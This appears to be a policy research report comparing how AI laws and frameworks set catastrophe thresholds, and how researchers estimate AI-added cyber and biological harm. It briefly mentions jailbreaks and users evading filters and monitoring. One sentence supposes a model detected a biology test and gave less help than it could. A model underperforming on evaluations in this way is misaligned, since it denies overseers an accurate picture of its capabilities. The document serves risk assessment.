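Other definitions also imply a dollar amount per casualty. A Delphi study published in 2026, in which experts rated AI risks in several rounds, gave more than one million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses as examples of a catastrophe. That implies $100,000 per death. OpenAI's 2025 definition of severe harm implies only a range, because it refers to "thousands" of casualties and "hundreds of billions" of dollars. If those terms mean 2,000 to 9,000 people and $200 billion to $900 billion, the amount is between $22 million and $450 million per casualty.

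The last column compares each rate with $14.2 million, the US Department of Transportation's current value of a statistical life.

| Definition | Casualty limit | Money limit | Implied rate per casualty | Multiple of $14.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | "Mass casualties" | $500 million | Cannot be calculated | – |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft; original RAISE Act | 100 dead or seriously injured | $1 billion | $10 million | 0.7 |
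| SB 53 and RAISE Act, final | 50 dead or seriously injured | $1 billion | $20 million | 1.4 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | $22 million to $450 million | 1.6 to 32 |
| Delphi study, 2026 | 1 million dead | $100 billion | $100,000 | 0.007 |

The higher the rate, the stricter a definition is about casualties relative to financial losses. The final SB 53 and the draft it replaced come closest to the government's figure of $14.2 million per death. At that rate, the final bill's limit of 50 deaths is worth $710 million, which is not far from its $1 billion limit. The Delphi study's limits are much further apart, since a million deaths would be worth $14.2 trillion, 142 times its financial limit.

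SB 53 counts a serious injury the same as a death, but an injury is normally valued at a fraction of the value of a statistical life, which applies to deaths. If a serious injury were valued at a tenth of a death, the harm from an attack that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody would be valued at about $72 million. That attack would still be catastrophic under SB 53, while one that caused $900 million in property damage alone would not.

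The definitions also set very different minimum levels of harm. An attack that kills 200 people counts as catastrophic under California's law but falls well short of severe harm as OpenAI defined it five months before the law passed. A developer that designs its capability thresholds only to prevent thousands of deaths could therefore overlook models it is expected to assess under the law.

### Whether lawmakers meant the limits to be equal

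One objection to these calculations is that two alternative limits don't have to be equally serious. An airline may charge extra for a suitcase that weighs more than 23 kilograms or measures more than 158 centimetres in total, but that doesn't mean it considers a kilogram equivalent to about seven centimetres, because each limit deals with a different problem. Lawmakers may similarly have thought that 50 casualties and a billion dollars in damage were each bad enough to justify regulation, without thinking that they were equally bad.

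The history of the laws supports this objection. California halved the casualty limit within two months and left the money limit alone, though legislators would have had a reason to change both together if they had meant them to be equivalent. If the limits are read as an exchange rate, this change doubled the dollar value of a casualty from $10 million to $20 million. The committee's September list of major changes does not mention it, but that list covers only changes that narrowed the bill, and this one widened it. It is more likely that legislators wanted to cover smaller attacks on people than that they had changed how much they valued human life.

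SB 1047 would have raised its dollar limit each year with consumer prices, but SB 53 does not adjust its $1 billion limit for inflation. If prices rise by 3 percent a year, that limit will be worth about $744 million in today's money after ten years. Without any decision to value lives less, the implied rate per casualty will fall from $20 million to about $15 million.

The two limits would have to represent equal severity only if lawmakers wanted to cover every harm above some level of severity and nothing below it. If they set that level at 50 deaths and valued each death at $14.2 million, the equivalent property damage would be $710 million. A $1 billion limit would then miss damage between $710 million and $1 billion. Lawmakers could reasonably accept this gap because insurance can make up for lost property but not for a lost life, and because round numbers are easier to write into a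 law.

Implied exchange rates are therefore poor evidence of what lawmakers think a life is worth, but they are more useful for checking whether a definition is consistent. Whatever the drafters intended, a developer has the same legal duties for a risk of 51 serious injuries as for a risk of $1.1 billion in damage, and none of those duties for a risk of $900 million in damage. A 40 percent gap between the implied rate and the government's figure is easy to accept because both are rough, but a 142-fold gap suggests that the two limits describe disasters of quite different sizes. Anyone who uses such a definition should ask whether that was intended.

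Researchers have begun to adopt the American limits. Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, examine how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. Stephen Casper told the Harvard Gazette, in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), that he and his colleagues define a major event as a terrorist incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damages, and that they took these limits from AI laws.

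That makes the study easier to compare with the laws, but it adds no evidence that the limits are set at the right level. The study and the laws also don't fully match. The study is about terrorists who use AI, so it can include a cyberattack that people direct from beginning to end, which California's definition seems to exclude.

### The EU code and harmful manipulation

The European Union's approach includes political harm but has no common numerical threshold. Its AI Act requires the developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The code's safety and security chapter requires every signatory with such a model to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;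 cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

The code defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting people's beliefs or behaviour through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. Manipulation qualifies if it could undermine democratic processes or fundamental rights on a large scale, even if nobody dies or loses property.

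For each of the four risks, a company must set acceptance criteria, which are conditions for judging whether the risk is low enough to go ahead. It must define these criteria as measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and may add other measures such as estimates of risk. It must include at least one tier that the model has not reached, allow a safety margin, and explain why a model that meets the criteria is acceptably safe. If the risks are not acceptable, the company promises not to release the model until it has reduced them.

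A company could, for example, set a tier for manipulation at the point where a model changes political opinions more than trained human campaigners do. It could test for this without knowing how many votes would change or what a changed vote is worth. OpenAI used a similar comparison for persuasion until April 2025, when it removed the category from its framework. Three months later, the code included manipulation among the risks that its signatories, which include OpenAI, must address.

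Like company policies, the code has separate gates for different risks, but companies can't leave out any of the four. The gates don't have to be equally strict. One company could set a very low tier for manipulation and another a very high one, and both could justify their choice. Companies must also judge whether the overall systemic risk is acceptable, but the code contains no formula for adding a risk of manipulation to a risk of biological attack. The EU's AI Office is better placed than the public to notice differences in strictness, because signatories have to give it access to their full frameworks.

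## Cyber harm converted into dollars a year

The laws in California and New York set a limit in dollars but give no method for estimating how much damage a particular model would do. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues estimated how much Anthropic's Mythos Preview model would add to the world's annual losses from cybercrime under each release condition. Their central estimate for access through a public interface was $67.9 billion a year.

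### The baseline of $500 billion

The calculation starts with the harm that would occur without the model, which Anterola and colleagues put at $500 billion a year. They take this figure from Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), who reviewed 27 earlier estimates, scaled up surveys of British businesses and US individuals to the whole world, and used figures for worldwide cybersecurity spending. The total covers direct losses, the cost of responding to attacks and spending on defence. It leaves out stolen intellectual property and damage to reputations, which are harder to measure.

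Anterola and colleagues then divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack, which they call pathways. For each one they choose a number of attempts a year, a success rate and a cost per success. For account theft, they assume 80 million attempts a year, a 10 percent success rate and a cost of $10,000 per success, which comes to $80 billion. At the other extreme, they assume 12 attempts a year to compromise systems on a national scale, with the same success rate and a cost of $10 billion per success.

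### Subtracting the baseline

The added harm on each pathway is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it:

ΔE[H] = (N_AI × P_AI × h_AI) − (N_0 × P_0 × h_0)

As before, N is the number of attempts, P the probability of success and h the harm per success. A model could raise any of the three. In their main calculation, the authors keep the harm per success fixed. They also leave existing attacks as they are, so these cancel out in the subtraction and only the extra attempts remain:

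ΔE[H] = q × N_0 × P_AI × h_0

Here q is the number of extra attempts as a share of the baseline, and P_AI is the success rate of those extra attempts. For account theft, the authors assume that the model causes 20 percent more attempts (16 million) and that 12 percent of them succeed. At $10,000 per successful theft, that adds $19.2 billion in harm a year.

The table groups the ten pathways by type of attacker.

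| Attackers | Baseline harm a year | Extra attempts | Success rate of extra attempts | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-skill criminals | $120 billion | 15–20% | 12% | $26.4 billion |
| Organised fraud, and ransomware against smaller firms | $140 billion | 10–15% | 20–30% | $23.25 billion |
| Skilled groups that attack large companies | $150 billion | 10% | 60% | $18 billion |
| Elite groups | $60 billion | 5% | 1% | $0.24 billion |
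| State-level attackers | $30 billion | 2% | 0.1–0.2% | $0.01 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | | | $67.9 billion |

The high-volume crime in the first two rows adds $49.65 billion, or 73 percent of the total. The last two rows add almost nothing, because the authors assume the model would draw less skilled people into the hardest attacks, where nearly all of them would fail.

The calculation assumes the model doesn't help criminals who are already active. This is surprising, since a model that helps newcomers would presumably help active criminals too. If the success rates in the first three rows applied to all attempts, old and new, the added harm would be about $164 billion instead of $67.9 billion.

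### Multipliers for each release condition

Anterola and colleagues compare release conditions by multiplying the added harm under public access by an exposure multiplier, s. The multiplier is 1 for public access. It is 2 for downloadable weights, because the company loses control over how people use the model. Restrictions bring it below 1, by an amount that depends on the attacker.

| Release condition | Low-skill criminals | Skilled groups | State-level attackers | Added harm a year |
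|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 2 | 2 | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public interface | 1 | 1 | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public interface with safety filters | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.45 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.090 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

Vetting excludes low-skill criminals much better than it excludes states, which can set up front companies or recruit insiders. Skilled groups' share of the added harm therefore rises from about a quarter under public access to about half when only vetted customers have access.

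The authors break the multiplier down further:

s = A × C × T × D + L

A is the share of attackers who get access, C is the share of the model's ability that remains after safeguards, T is the amount of use the company allows, and D is the chance that monitoring misses the misuse. L is leakage, such as theft of the weights. In an invented example, a tenth of attackers get access, 80 percent of the ability remains, usage limits halve what attackers can do, and monitoring misses 30 percent of misuse. Multiplying these gives 0.012, and adding leakage of 0.001 brings the multiplier to 0.013, or 1.3 percent of public access.

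That would just meet the target the authors derive. They ask how far exposure would have to fall to bring the added harm down to $1 billion a year:

s_max = $1 billion / $67.9 billion = 0.0147

Exposure can be at most about 1.5 percent of its level under public access, or about 0.7 percent if the limit is $500 million. Safety filters fall far short of this, leaving 58 percent of the harm in place according to the paper's table. Access for vetted customers meets the 1.5 percent target, with an average exposure of about 0.5 percent, but it would fail if vetting were a little more than three times as leaky as the paper assumes.

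They have no measurements of these multipliers and call them targets for an audit. An auditor would need to know how often identity checks accept the wrong people, how often users get around filters and monitoring, how often criminals take over legitimate accounts, and how well the company protects the weights. Some of this information may not be public.

### How much the total depends on its inputs

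Every figure in the calculation scales with the baseline. At the ends of the baseline's 90 percent interval, $100 billion and $1 trillion, the added harm under public access is $13.6 billion and $135.8 billion a year, both above $1 billion. The assumed increases in attempts matter just as much. They would have to be 68 times smaller to bring the central figure down to $1 billion, with account theft, for example, rising by 0.3 percent instead of 20 percent. The conclusion about public access would therefore hold despite fairly large errors, although the paper gives no evidence for the percentages.

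The division of harm among attackers has weaker support. The authors chose the values for the ten pathways to add up to $500 billion, and they acknowledge that the large share assigned to high-volume crime is a modelling choice, not a finding. Moving $50 billion of baseline harm from high-volume crime to elite and state-level attacks would leave the total baseline unchanged but lower the added harm by about $9 billion.

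The fit also mixes different kinds of cost. The $500 billion includes what companies spend on defence even if nobody attacks them, but the formula counts only the harm from successful attacks. Fitting the formula to the full total therefore overstates the number of successful attacks or the cost of each.

They also treat the $500 billion as the harm in a world without AI, although criminals were using AI before the estimate appeared. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the University of California, Berkeley, describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort 17 organisations in a month. The $500 billion may therefore already include some of the harm that the calculation adds to it.

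For skilled groups, the authors take the success rate from a test on a simulated corporate network, where Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts. An earlier evaluation gave three in ten, which would lower the total to $58.9 billion. The authors also estimate the rate by multiplying the probabilities for each stage of an attack, which gives 8.4 percent and would lower the total to about $52 billion. They leave the sevenfold gap between 8.4 percent and the six-in-ten test result as an open question.

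The calculation also leaves out the harm that defensive uses of AI could prevent. A model that finds flaws for attackers can also find them for the people who fix them. The authors think defensive AI is most mature against high-volume crime, where they expect most of the harm, so they test what happens if it prevents part of that harm.

| Share of added high-volume crime that defensive AI prevents | Total added harm a year |
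|---|---|
| None | $67.9 billion |
| 25% | $55.5 billion |
| 50% | $43.1 billion |
| 75% | $30.7 billion |
| All | $18.25 billion |

Even in the last row, the total is 18 times the $1 billion reference.

A fixed percentage may be the wrong way to count this benefit, because the benefit can depend on who gets the model first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a release as a game in which a company decides when attackers and defenders receive a new model. Both sides then race to exploit or patch the same software flaws. An attacker only needs a working exploit, while a defender has to write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. In this game, giving the defender the model first helps the defender, but giving it to both sides at once doesn't and can even leave the defender worse off. Mozilla, for example, used Mythos Preview to find and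 fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before the public could use the model.

The values for what each side can do in the game come from a panel of language models, and the game covers software flaws but not fraud, which accounts for much of the harm that Anterola and colleagues estimate. Still, the game suggests that giving defenders access first could reduce the harm from a later public release. The multipliers that Anterola and colleagues use can't represent this head start, because they differ by release condition and type of attacker but stay fixed over time.

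### A yearly total set against a limit for one incident

The $1 billion reference comes from California's SB 53, where it applies to damage from a single incident. Anterola and colleagues compare it with a yearly total for all attacks. They acknowledge the mismatch and use the figure only as an order of magnitude.

A successful attack on one of the four high-volume pathways typically costs between $10,000 and $550,000, far below the legal limit. Only the two state-level pathways average more than $1 billion per success. With the paper's inputs, public access to the model would add 0.0026 such successes a year, or about one every 380 years. The costliest kind of attack by elite groups averages $500 million, so some of these could also exceed $1 billion, and the model would add about one success of this kind every three years.

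The same inputs give a yearly loss 68 times the reference but only a small chance of the kind of incident the law describes. A company that wanted to lower the yearly total would concentrate on fraud and other common crime, while one that wanted to avoid a billion-dollar incident would concentrate on elite and state-level attackers, who are the hardest to keep out by vetting.

A limit on yearly harm is a reasonable rule, and it covers the many small losses that the law leaves out. But it needs its own justification. A limit of $1 billion a year is 0.2 percent of the baseline, and nobody has argued that an increase of this size is intolerable while a smaller one is acceptable.

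### Expert estimates and simulation

The structure of the calculation comes from Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, most of whom work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies how to manage risks from AI. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose a set of representative scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and attack.
2. Break each scenario down into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success at each stage and the damage per success.
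3. Estimate these values for a world without AI, using past incidents and expert review.
4. Choose indicators of what a model can do, usually benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
5. Ask experts how each value would change if criminals had a model that could solve the benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers into a range of yearly harm.

In the fifth step, experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies within that range. They discuss the answers as a group and revise their own. In the sixth step, a computer repeatedly picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, and calculates the harm. The results form a distribution, which supports statements such as "there is a 10 percent chance that losses will exceed $5 billion".

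Anterola and colleagues used this structure but skipped the expert survey and the simulation. Their range of $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion reflects only uncertainty about the baseline, so the true uncertainty must be greater.

Murray and colleagues see it as a major advantage of numerical estimates that events can prove them wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses don't change, the model needs correcting. This check works for large effects, but statistics on yearly losses probably couldn't confirm or refute the $67.9 billion estimate, because it is only 14 percent of a baseline that is uncertain by a factor of ten.

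Murray and colleagues also warn that the method probably underestimates the total risk where a few rare disasters cause most of the damage, and they recommend modelling such events separately. Their calculation treats some related factors as independent. For instance, more criminals will attempt an attack if it is more likely to succeed, but the calculation doesn't include this link.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Nine of the 43 security experts they approached agreed to take part in a two-round survey on one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. That scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert in each round. For the other eight kinds of attack, the researchers used a language model instructed to answer as five different security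 experts, and a human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

They found that the best AI systems of the time raised the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. Expected harm fell in the other two, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies. They attribute this partly to the language model's prediction that AI tools would get in the attackers' way. The model's ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, which lowers the average when the baseline includes a small chance of very large losses. The fall may therefore be weak evidence about AI's effect on these harms.

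In the scenario with human experts, the language model's estimates of probabilities were within 6 percent of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. Because these differences multiply, the rise in total harm could be more than ten times as large with the human estimates as with the language model's. The experts also disagreed most about quantities, and one of them gave a value for criminals with AI that was a third of the value without it. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions for now. They published them so that experts can see precisely where they disagree.

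The indicators also go out of date quickly. The researchers in this cyber study took 55 percent on one of their two benchmarks as the state of the art in October 2025. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had rejected the same benchmark because leading models solved about 93 percent of it and its scores no longer distinguished between them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper from a workshop on the subject, still places both of the SaferAI group's studies among a small number of foundational publications in the field.

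### Updating the estimate with a Bayesian network

Jackson and her co-authors proposed in January 2026 that thresholds for cyber risk should draw on Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with arrows showing which depend on which. When analysts get new evidence about one quantity, they can recalculate the probabilities of the rest. The SaferAI group uses such networks to combine its estimates, while Jackson and her co-authors place more emphasis on combining different kinds of evidence and continually updating the result.

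A small example with invented numbers shows the principle. Suppose analysts see a 30 percent chance that a model is a strong help to criminals, in which case it would add $10 billion of harm a year. Otherwise it would add $1 billion. The expected harm is 0.3 × $10 billion + 0.7 × $1 billion = $3.7 billion. The model then passes a test that 80 percent of strongly helpful models pass, but only 20 percent of the others. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is a strong help rises to

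(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 63 percent

and the expected harm rises to about $6.7 billion. An incident report or a study of real users could change it again.

A network could also correct a weakness in the $67.9 billion figure. Anterola and colleagues add their ten pathways together as if they were separate, but criminals can use stolen accounts to carry out other attacks, so the sum may count some losses twice. They recommend a model that includes such links. But a network would still need a probability for every link, and experts would again have to estimate the probabilities where no data exist.

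Jackson and colleagues criticise companies for basing thresholds on benchmarks or narrow scenarios with little connection to evidence, and they want thresholds to be quantitative. They use phishing as a case study but do not propose a specific threshold.

### Why the trigger is a capability test

Anterola and colleagues propose that a company must strengthen its safeguards once a model can complete all 32 steps of the attack on the simulated corporate network. They use the dollar estimate of harm to explain why this ability matters and which release conditions need scrutiny, but the threshold does not depend on that estimate. This follows the advice of Koessler and colleagues to base decisions mainly on capability thresholds.

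One reason is that the test gives a clear dividing line. No model released before 2026 had completed the attack. GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six, although both models, from April 2026, averaged 22 steps. The authors think a line between never and sometimes completing the attack is easier to defend than a success rate such as 5 percent, which someone would have to justify. Independent evaluators can also repeat the test, whereas only the company has most of the data needed to check an exposure multiplier.

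The dollar estimate would also be a poor trigger because it hardly depends on the test result. If a model never completed the attack, the calculation would still give $49.9 billion of added harm under public access, since only the figure for skilled groups uses the test result. A limit of $1 billion a year would therefore rule out public access to models well below the proposed threshold.

The test must be run under fixed conditions. Models succeed more often when they can use more computing power, so the paper sets a budget of 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. It also requires evaluators to fix the number of attempts in advance, because a model that succeeds on 2 percent of attempts has an 18 percent chance of at least one success in ten attempts, but an 87 percent chance in a hundred.

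To prevent one lucky attempt from deciding the result, the authors require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But they use the Clopper–Pearson interval, whose lower end is above zero whenever there is at least one success. For one success in ten attempts, it is about 0.25 percent at the usual 95 percent level. A single completed attack would therefore still trigger the safeguards. That may be a sensible precaution, but it is stricter than the rule the authors describe.

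The higher proposed levels cover models that find software flaws on their own and models that break into well-defended systems without help. These levels matter more for newer models, since two models had already passed the lowest level by April 2026.

A capability test also lacks the main advantage of expected harm, because a company can't use the result to check whether its cyber threshold is as strict as its biological one. The company would still need two things to make that comparison: the cyber estimates that the authors don't trust enough to use as a trigger, and a similar estimate for biology.

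## Biological attack measured in expected deaths

Estimates of how many deaths AI could add through biological attacks rest on expert judgement and have very wide ranges. In the most detailed estimate, expected deaths from attacks by individuals would rise from about 2,000 a year to 14,000 if AI systems could coach people through laboratory work and attack planning. The 90 percent range for the higher figure runs from 1,200 to 305,000.

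### Why the cyber formula gives no number

Anterola and colleagues start their biological analysis with the same expected-harm formula they use for cyber but put no values into it. The number of sophisticated attacks a year is effectively zero in the modern era, nobody has observed such an attack succeed from start to finish, and the number of casualties per success is hypothetical. The 2001 anthrax letters, the deadliest biological attack in modern US history, killed five people, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. Entering zero for the number of attempts would make the expected harm zero however much a model helped, which would be wrong if the model led more people to try.

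The authors make the most progress on estimating the probability of success. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to escaping detection, and multiply the chances of completing each stage once the earlier ones are done. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 50 percent chance at each of two stages that depend mainly on information, and a 5 percent chance at each of two that depend on hands-on skill. The chance of completing all four is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 1,600. A model that made success certain at both information stages would raise this to 1 in 400, the most that help with those stages could achieve. A model that raised the chance of success at just one hands-on stage to 50 percent would bring the overall chance to 1 in 160.

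Anterola and colleagues therefore care most about help at the hardest stages. They also warn that simple multiplication gives too low a result when an attacker can choose between several routes through a stage. If two independent routes each have a 5 percent chance of success, the chance of getting through is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 percent. They expect laboratory automation and specialised design software to make the hands-on stages easier over time.

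No biological test is equivalent to the simulated corporate network used for cyber. Some tests are too easy for current models, and others cover only one or two stages. Anthropic's trials with experts come closest to covering the whole chain, but outsiders can't repeat them. Scores in these trials rose from one model to the next, but Anthropic judged the following model, Claude Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful than its predecessor. The drop may be noise, since the samples were small, or the model may have detected the test and given less help than it could.

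The paper can therefore only describe what a biological threshold would look like. A model would cross it if a simulation based on expert estimates gave at least a 10 percent chance that the model multiplies the probability of a successful attack by more than a set factor, such as two. The increase would also have to come mainly from the hardest stages of an attack, for which nobody has yet collected expert estimates.

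### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

Other researchers have asked experts directly for the probability of the final outcome. The largest survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert's answer was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

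If each epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people, a rise in annual probability from 0.3 to 1.5 percent would add 1,200 expected deaths a year, or $17 billion at the US Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per death. The actual figures would be higher because the probabilities cover only epidemics that kill at least 100,000 people.

The experts thought that two safeguards could remove about nine tenths of the added risk. They put the yearly risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus, and at 0.4 percent with both safeguards in place, compared with a baseline of 0.3 percent. The first safeguard is for AI companies to keep the weights of their leading models closed and protect the models against jailbreaking, the use of prompts that get around a model's refusals. The second is for companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers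 and orders. As with cyber, the risk depends heavily on the release condition, although an AI company can't impose DNA screening by itself.

### From test results to deaths a year

Righetti (2025) puts numbers into a formula in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. He considers only attacks in which one person or a very small group engineers a virus and causes an epidemic, which he defines as one that kills at least 10,000 people. He leaves out states, larger organisations and biological agents that don't spread from person to person, so his totals cover only part of the biological risk.

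His model multiplies six quantities: the number of people with a given level of training, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share who would not be stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the deaths that follow. He estimates most of these separately for biologists with doctorates, science and engineering graduates, and everyone else. His evidence comes from past attacks, comparisons with other kinds of violence, an earlier forecasting survey and interviews.

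He then changes the inputs to represent more capable AI. In his main scenario, a randomised trial has found that AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make an influenza virus by 10 percentage points, for instance from 1 to 11 percent, and judges have rated attack plans made with AI as satisfactory. In a more severe scenario, AI can also help identify new viruses that could cause an epidemic. All the figures assume companies add no safeguards. The ranges in the table are 90 percent intervals.

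| | Baseline | AI coaches laboratory work and planning | AI also helps find new viruses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) | 1.3% (0.17–14.6%) |
| Expected deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 52,000 (4,000–985,000) |
| Yearly chance, reviewers' median | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | – |
| Expected deaths a year, reviewers' median | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) | – |

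The reviewers were six subject experts and five "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Their medians are close to Righetti's, but they had read a draft of his reasoning before they answered, so the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. Some reviewers disagreed so much that their 90 percent ranges didn't overlap.

Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths in the main scenario at about $100 billion a year, using $8.75 million per death. At $14.2 million per death, the total is $170 billion, two and a half times the $67.9 billion that Anterola and colleagues calculated for cyber harms. However, their figure is for an existing model, while his is for a hypothetical one.

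The choice of average affects the estimate even more than the value assigned to a life. Righetti's central figures are medians from his simulation, but a decision based on expected harm requires the mean, which a few very high results can pull far above the median. If the results follow a lognormal distribution, a common assumption for quantities that vary by factors of ten, the ranges in the table imply a mean about four times the median. Expected deaths would then rise from about 8,000 to nearly 60,000 a year, and the increase would be valued at about $700 billion, compared with $100 billion using the medians.

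Much of the uncertainty comes from the size of the epidemic. Most of the sources Righetti consulted imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths, but much of that average comes from a small chance of epidemics that kill more than 100 million people. Without those, the average falls to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. Righetti uses a central value of 2.5 million and an upper limit of 10 million for his baseline and main scenario.

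Righetti is also very unsure how many people would attempt an attack. Public records contain about eight incidents with the poison ricin in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some of the experts he interviewed believed that more than ten people a year intend to use it, which is at least 30 times the rate of recorded incidents. Attackers' motivation and ability also interact. In his model, median deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the laboratory success rate of science graduates rises to 10 percent, and below 33,000 if only the share of graduates who would attempt an attack rises to one in a million. Both changes together push median deaths above 100,000 a year.

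The interaction between motivation and skill is one reason experts disagree about how much AI adds to the risk of biological attack. Such attacks may be rare because few people want to carry them out. As Transformer notes, American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, and almost nobody misuses that training. A model that teaches laboratory skills adds little risk if motivation is the main barrier, but it could add a great deal if a lack of skill is the main thing stopping people who want to attack.

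### The trial with novices

One large experiment, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), tested whether AI gives beginners those skills. It recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The participants worked independently in an equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus. They received safety training but no instruction in the methods, and the models ran without their usual safety filters.

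Five people in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with four in the AI group (5.2 percent). Chance alone would often produce a difference this large (P = 0.759), but with so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95 percent interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by about three quarters.

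The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In an analysis they had not planned, Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that AI helps at 85.5 percent. People with AI also tended to get further in tasks they didn't finish. But both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, and the AI group came to see the models as less helpful during the trial.

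The trial provides stronger evidence about the absolute gain than about the ratio. Righetti, who is also one of the trial's authors, set his laboratory threshold at a gain of 10 percentage points. The trial's point estimate is a loss of 1.4 points, and a 95 percent interval calculated from its counts runs from about 10 points worse to 7 points better. A gain of 10 points is therefore unlikely for these tasks and models, although the success rate could still double. The comparison is loose because his threshold concerns graduates who work on influenza for three months.

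A threshold based on ratios could give a different answer. Anterola and colleagues would act if there were at least a 10 percent chance that a model doubles an attacker's probability of success. If the uncertainty in the trial's estimate for a typical task is roughly lognormal, the chance that the true ratio exceeds two is about 13 percent. The trial doesn't meet their other conditions, since it covers only part of an attack. Their proposal also has a drawback, because a smaller and less precise trial with the same central estimate would be more likely to trigger the threshold, though that may be appropriate caution.

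The trial also used models from mid-2025. On the virology troubleshooting test, where experts average about 22 percent, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, scored about 35 percent, and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored about 52 percent. Hong and colleagues' results show that a model with a high score on such tests doesn't necessarily help a beginner in the laboratory, but the results are weak evidence about how much the models of late 2026 would help.

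### Judging forecasts without a record

The trial offered a rare chance to check biological forecasts against an outcome. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results. The median forecaster expected 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group to succeed. Virologists were the least accurate, at 30 and 40 percent, and superforecasters were the most accurate, at 8 and 16 percent.

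Experts underestimated how well AI models would do on written tests, although they overestimated how much the models would help people in the laboratory. Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's first survey thought AI would not match the top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a non-profit that studies pandemic risks, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

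The o3 result also raises doubts about the forecast of 1.5 percent. The experts had expected the yearly risk to reach that level once AI matched the virologists. But when Parry and colleagues surveyed their 77 forecasters, in August 2025 at the earliest, the median risk for 2028 was still 0.3 percent. Their definition was slightly broader because it also included outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. The two panels may have held different views, or the forecasters may have decided that the test meant less than the first panel had assumed. Either way, a company that treated the rise to 1.5 percent as an established effect of passing the test would have relied on a number that the next panel did not support.

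After learning the trial's results, the forecasters who answered again lowered their median from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. They put the risk at 0.7 percent, roughly double their original estimate, if a hypothetical future trial found that 25 percent of the AI group succeeded and only 5 percent of the internet group. The risk of an outbreak would rise less than the fivefold gain in laboratory success, presumably because the other barriers would remain. The figures include accidents such as laboratory leaks as well as attacks, so they overstate the risk from deliberate misuse.

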